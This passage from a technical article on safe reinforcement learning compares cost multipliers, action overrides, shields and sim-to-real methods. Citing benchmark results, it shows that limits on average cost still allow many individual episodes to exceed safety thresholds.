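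Strong regret still uses each policy's expected cost. The policy with one disaster in 100 episodes adds nothing to strong regret, because its expected cost of 10 is below the budget. Müller and colleagues claim only that their learner is safe in most episodes, since it starts without knowing which actions are safe.

### How often agents break the limit while training

Researchers have usually compared these methods by average cost. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals. Their tests suggested that simple multiplier methods could match or outperform more complex ones such as Constrained Policy Optimization.

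Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark, with a budget of 25. Their own method, CSPO, finished within budget on all nine. PPO with a standard multiplier finished over budget on four tasks, by up to 5.5. With a PID-controlled multiplier, it finished over budget on four, by up to 7.7. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Leaving them out makes noisy training runs easier to compare, but the interquartile mean of the 100 episodes in the opening example would be zero.

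Belouadah and colleagues also report how often each method violated the constraint, but they count training epochs whose average cost exceeded the limit, and they ignore the first 30% of training. An epoch with 99 safe episodes and one disastrous one would count as safe if its average cost stayed within the limit.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the ADRC multiplier, measured the violation rate, which is the share of all training episodes whose total cost exceeds 25. The table gives their results for PPO on RacecarGoal, in which a simulated race car has to reach a target without entering hazardous areas.

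| Multiplier | Violation rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% | 54 |
| PID | 72% | 49 |
| ADRC | 47% | 30 |

The rates varied by around 20 percentage points between random seeds, so the difference between the standard and PID multipliers could be due to chance. ADRC's advantage looks more reliable on this task, but it did not appear on a task where a car has to press buttons. There, DDPG broke the limit in about 99% of episodes with all three multipliers.

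All three average costs in the table are above 25, so these agents failed to meet even the average limit during training. The high violation rates therefore do not show that meeting the average limit is insufficient. Better evidence comes from a simulated hopping robot, whose average cost over training stayed within the budget of 25 with every method:

| Algorithm | Multiplier | Average cost | Violation rate |
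|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PID | 23.9 | 40% |
| PPO | ADRC | 17.4 | 17% |
| TRPO | PID | 24.4 | 39% |
| TRPO | ADRC | 12.0 | 0.9% |

This pattern is expected. If episode costs spread evenly around their average and the algorithm steers that average to the budget, about half the episodes will exceed the budget. The problem continues after training. On a swimming task, the final policy from TRPO with PID had an average cost of 21 but exceeded 25 in 38% of episodes.

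A designer who cares about individual episodes can set the budget below the real limit. For example, if costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the average has to be about 13 to keep 99% of episodes below 25. This caution can reduce reward. For the hopping robot, TRPO's reward was about a quarter lower with ADRC than with PID.

### Overriding unsafe actions

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compares a multiplier with an override. The agent balances a simulated machine and also decides how long to wait before its next action, since frequent updates use computing power and bandwidth. Before each action, a simple model predicts how far the machine will tilt by the next decision. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the override replaces the action with one from a standard linear controller and shortens the wait to the minimum. The multiplier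 version uses the same prediction but only subtracts a penalty from the reward.

The table gives the share of time steps in which the tilt exceeded the threshold. Haroon and colleagues tested trained models from three random seeds, with 100 episodes each. The best checkpoint is the saved model with the highest average reward per step.

| Machine | Multiplier, final model | Multiplier, best checkpoint | Override |
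|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 43% | 8% | 0 |
| Cart-pole | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 59% | 35% | 0 |

The cart-pole figure makes the multiplier look safer than it was. An episode ends when the pole tilts past the threshold, so each fall adds only one unsafe step, and many of the final model's episodes ended early. The quadrotor figure makes the multiplier look more dangerous than it was, because the safety threshold was 9.6 degrees but the simulation did not count a flight as failed until 30 degrees.

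The multiplier's target was a rate of 1%, so the quadrotor result is another failure to meet an average limit, and the penalty missed it by a wide margin. The override also let the agent wait longer between actions, so in this experiment it was better for both performance and safety.

Haroon and colleagues say the override has no violations "by construction", which is more than they prove. They show that each use of the backup controller brings a linear approximation of the machine closer to balance by one overall measure. They acknowledge that the tilt itself can still grow for a while, and that the proof does not by itself cover the real, nonlinear dynamics. The proof did not apply at all to a more complex quadrotor with 12 state variables. On that quadrotor, a multiplier combined with soft actor-critic had no violations either, so the learning algorithm matters as well as the choice between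 penalty and override.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) measures safety as the probability that a whole episode stays within the limits. Like SafeMPC, its filter, or shield, uses a Gaussian process to check before each action that a backup controller could still return the system to a known safe region. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield on ten simulated tasks with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and with PPO using a multiplier. The table gives the mean reward and safety probability at the end of training for four of the tasks.

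| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 31, 100% safe | 152, 98% safe | 171, 81% safe |
| Mountain car | 91, 100% safe | −30, 99.5% safe | 73, 88% safe |
| Route past an obstacle | 23, 100% safe | 15, 94% safe | 34, 0% safe |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, 100% safe | 1,005, 98% safe | 624, 0% safe |

The shield reached 100% on all ten tasks, while PPO with a multiplier stayed below 15% on six. An agent that spends a few steps outside the limits in every episode scores zero but may still be within an average budget. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that the multiplier failed to keep average cost within budget, but it does show that an average budget guarantees little about single episodes.

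Unlike the other methods, the shield had a working backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to be safe. It still broke limits early in training, before its model was accurate. On the hopping robot it intervened at every step, so the backup controller was always in control and the robot stayed upright without learning to hop. On the cart-pole task it earned about a fifth of CPO's reward. An engineer who can tolerate a failure in 2% of episodes might reasonably prefer CPO for that task.

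### When an average is the right target

A limit on average cost can be enough when costs add up across episodes, as many do. If a gearbox wears out after a million units of wear, a policy that causes an average of 10 units per episode will wear it out in about 100,000 episodes, whether the wear comes evenly or in bursts. An electricity bill adds up in the same way. An average limit is not enough for a drone's battery, because using little energy on one flight does not help a drone that runs out in the middle of the next.

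An average limit also suits crashes that are cheap to repair. Suppose a crash costs €1,000 and happens in 1% of episodes. Over 10,000 episodes the bill will be about €100,000, give or take €10,000, and a company can plan for that. An average limit doesn't suit a laboratory with one irreplaceable prototype, because the first crash ends the project. SOOPER's toy race car, which may bump into tyres, is closer to the company's case. An average limit is therefore reasonable if losses add up, no single loss is ruinous, and whoever bears them takes part in enough episodes for good and bad luck to even out. The last condition excludes most harm to people, since a pedestrian hit by a car gains nothing from other people's safe journeys.

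The most important argument from defenders of average-cost limits is that much training takes place in simulators, where violations do no damage. A violation rate of 81% in a simulated race is harmless. The finished policy still has to be safe on the real machine, which depends on how closely the simulator matches that machine.

### From the simulator to the real robot

No simulator matches a real machine exactly, so engineers often use domain randomisation, which trains one policy in many simulators with different values for properties such as mass and friction. A limit on the average cost over all the simulators can again allow a high cost in some of them. Suppose a policy's expected cost is 0 in the half of the simulators with high friction and 40 in the half with low friction. Its average of 20 is within a budget of 25, but a real robot on a slippery floor will have an expected cost of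 about 40.

As and colleagues prove a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γLD/(1 − γ).

D is the average distance between the next states the simulators predict and the real ones, measured over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and a simulated cost of 20, a prediction error of 0.01 per step gives a bound of about 21, which is within budget, while an error of 0.1 gives about 30, which is over budget. Small errors matter because they affect the cost at every step of a long episode.

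Nobody can calculate D without data from the real machine, so SPiDR estimates the risk from disagreement between simulators. At each step, several simulators with different settings predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR multiplies the variance of their predictions by a constant and adds the result to the cost. This discourages the policy from entering situations where the predictions differ. In a test with a four-legged robot, disagreement rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. SPiDR works with standard training software because it changes only the cost signal.

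Yarden As and colleagues prove that the resulting policy meets the budget on the real machine if the extra cost is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. On two real robots, SPiDR's policies met their cost limits without practice on the hardware. Ordinary domain randomisation did not reliably meet the limits and performed no better on the tasks. This is good evidence that agents can make their mistakes in simulation and then stay within an average limit in reality.

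The proof depends on the choice of constant and on the simulators disagreeing where they are wrong. Like SOOPER's neural networks, the simulators may all make the same wrong prediction, for example because none models a worn joint, and SPiDR then adds no extra cost where it is most needed. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so it would allow the real robot one disaster in 100 episodes. Engineers can search for such disasters in simulation, where a million episodes may be inexpensive, and reject a policy whose worst episodes are unacceptable, but this search finds only failures that the simulators can reproduce.
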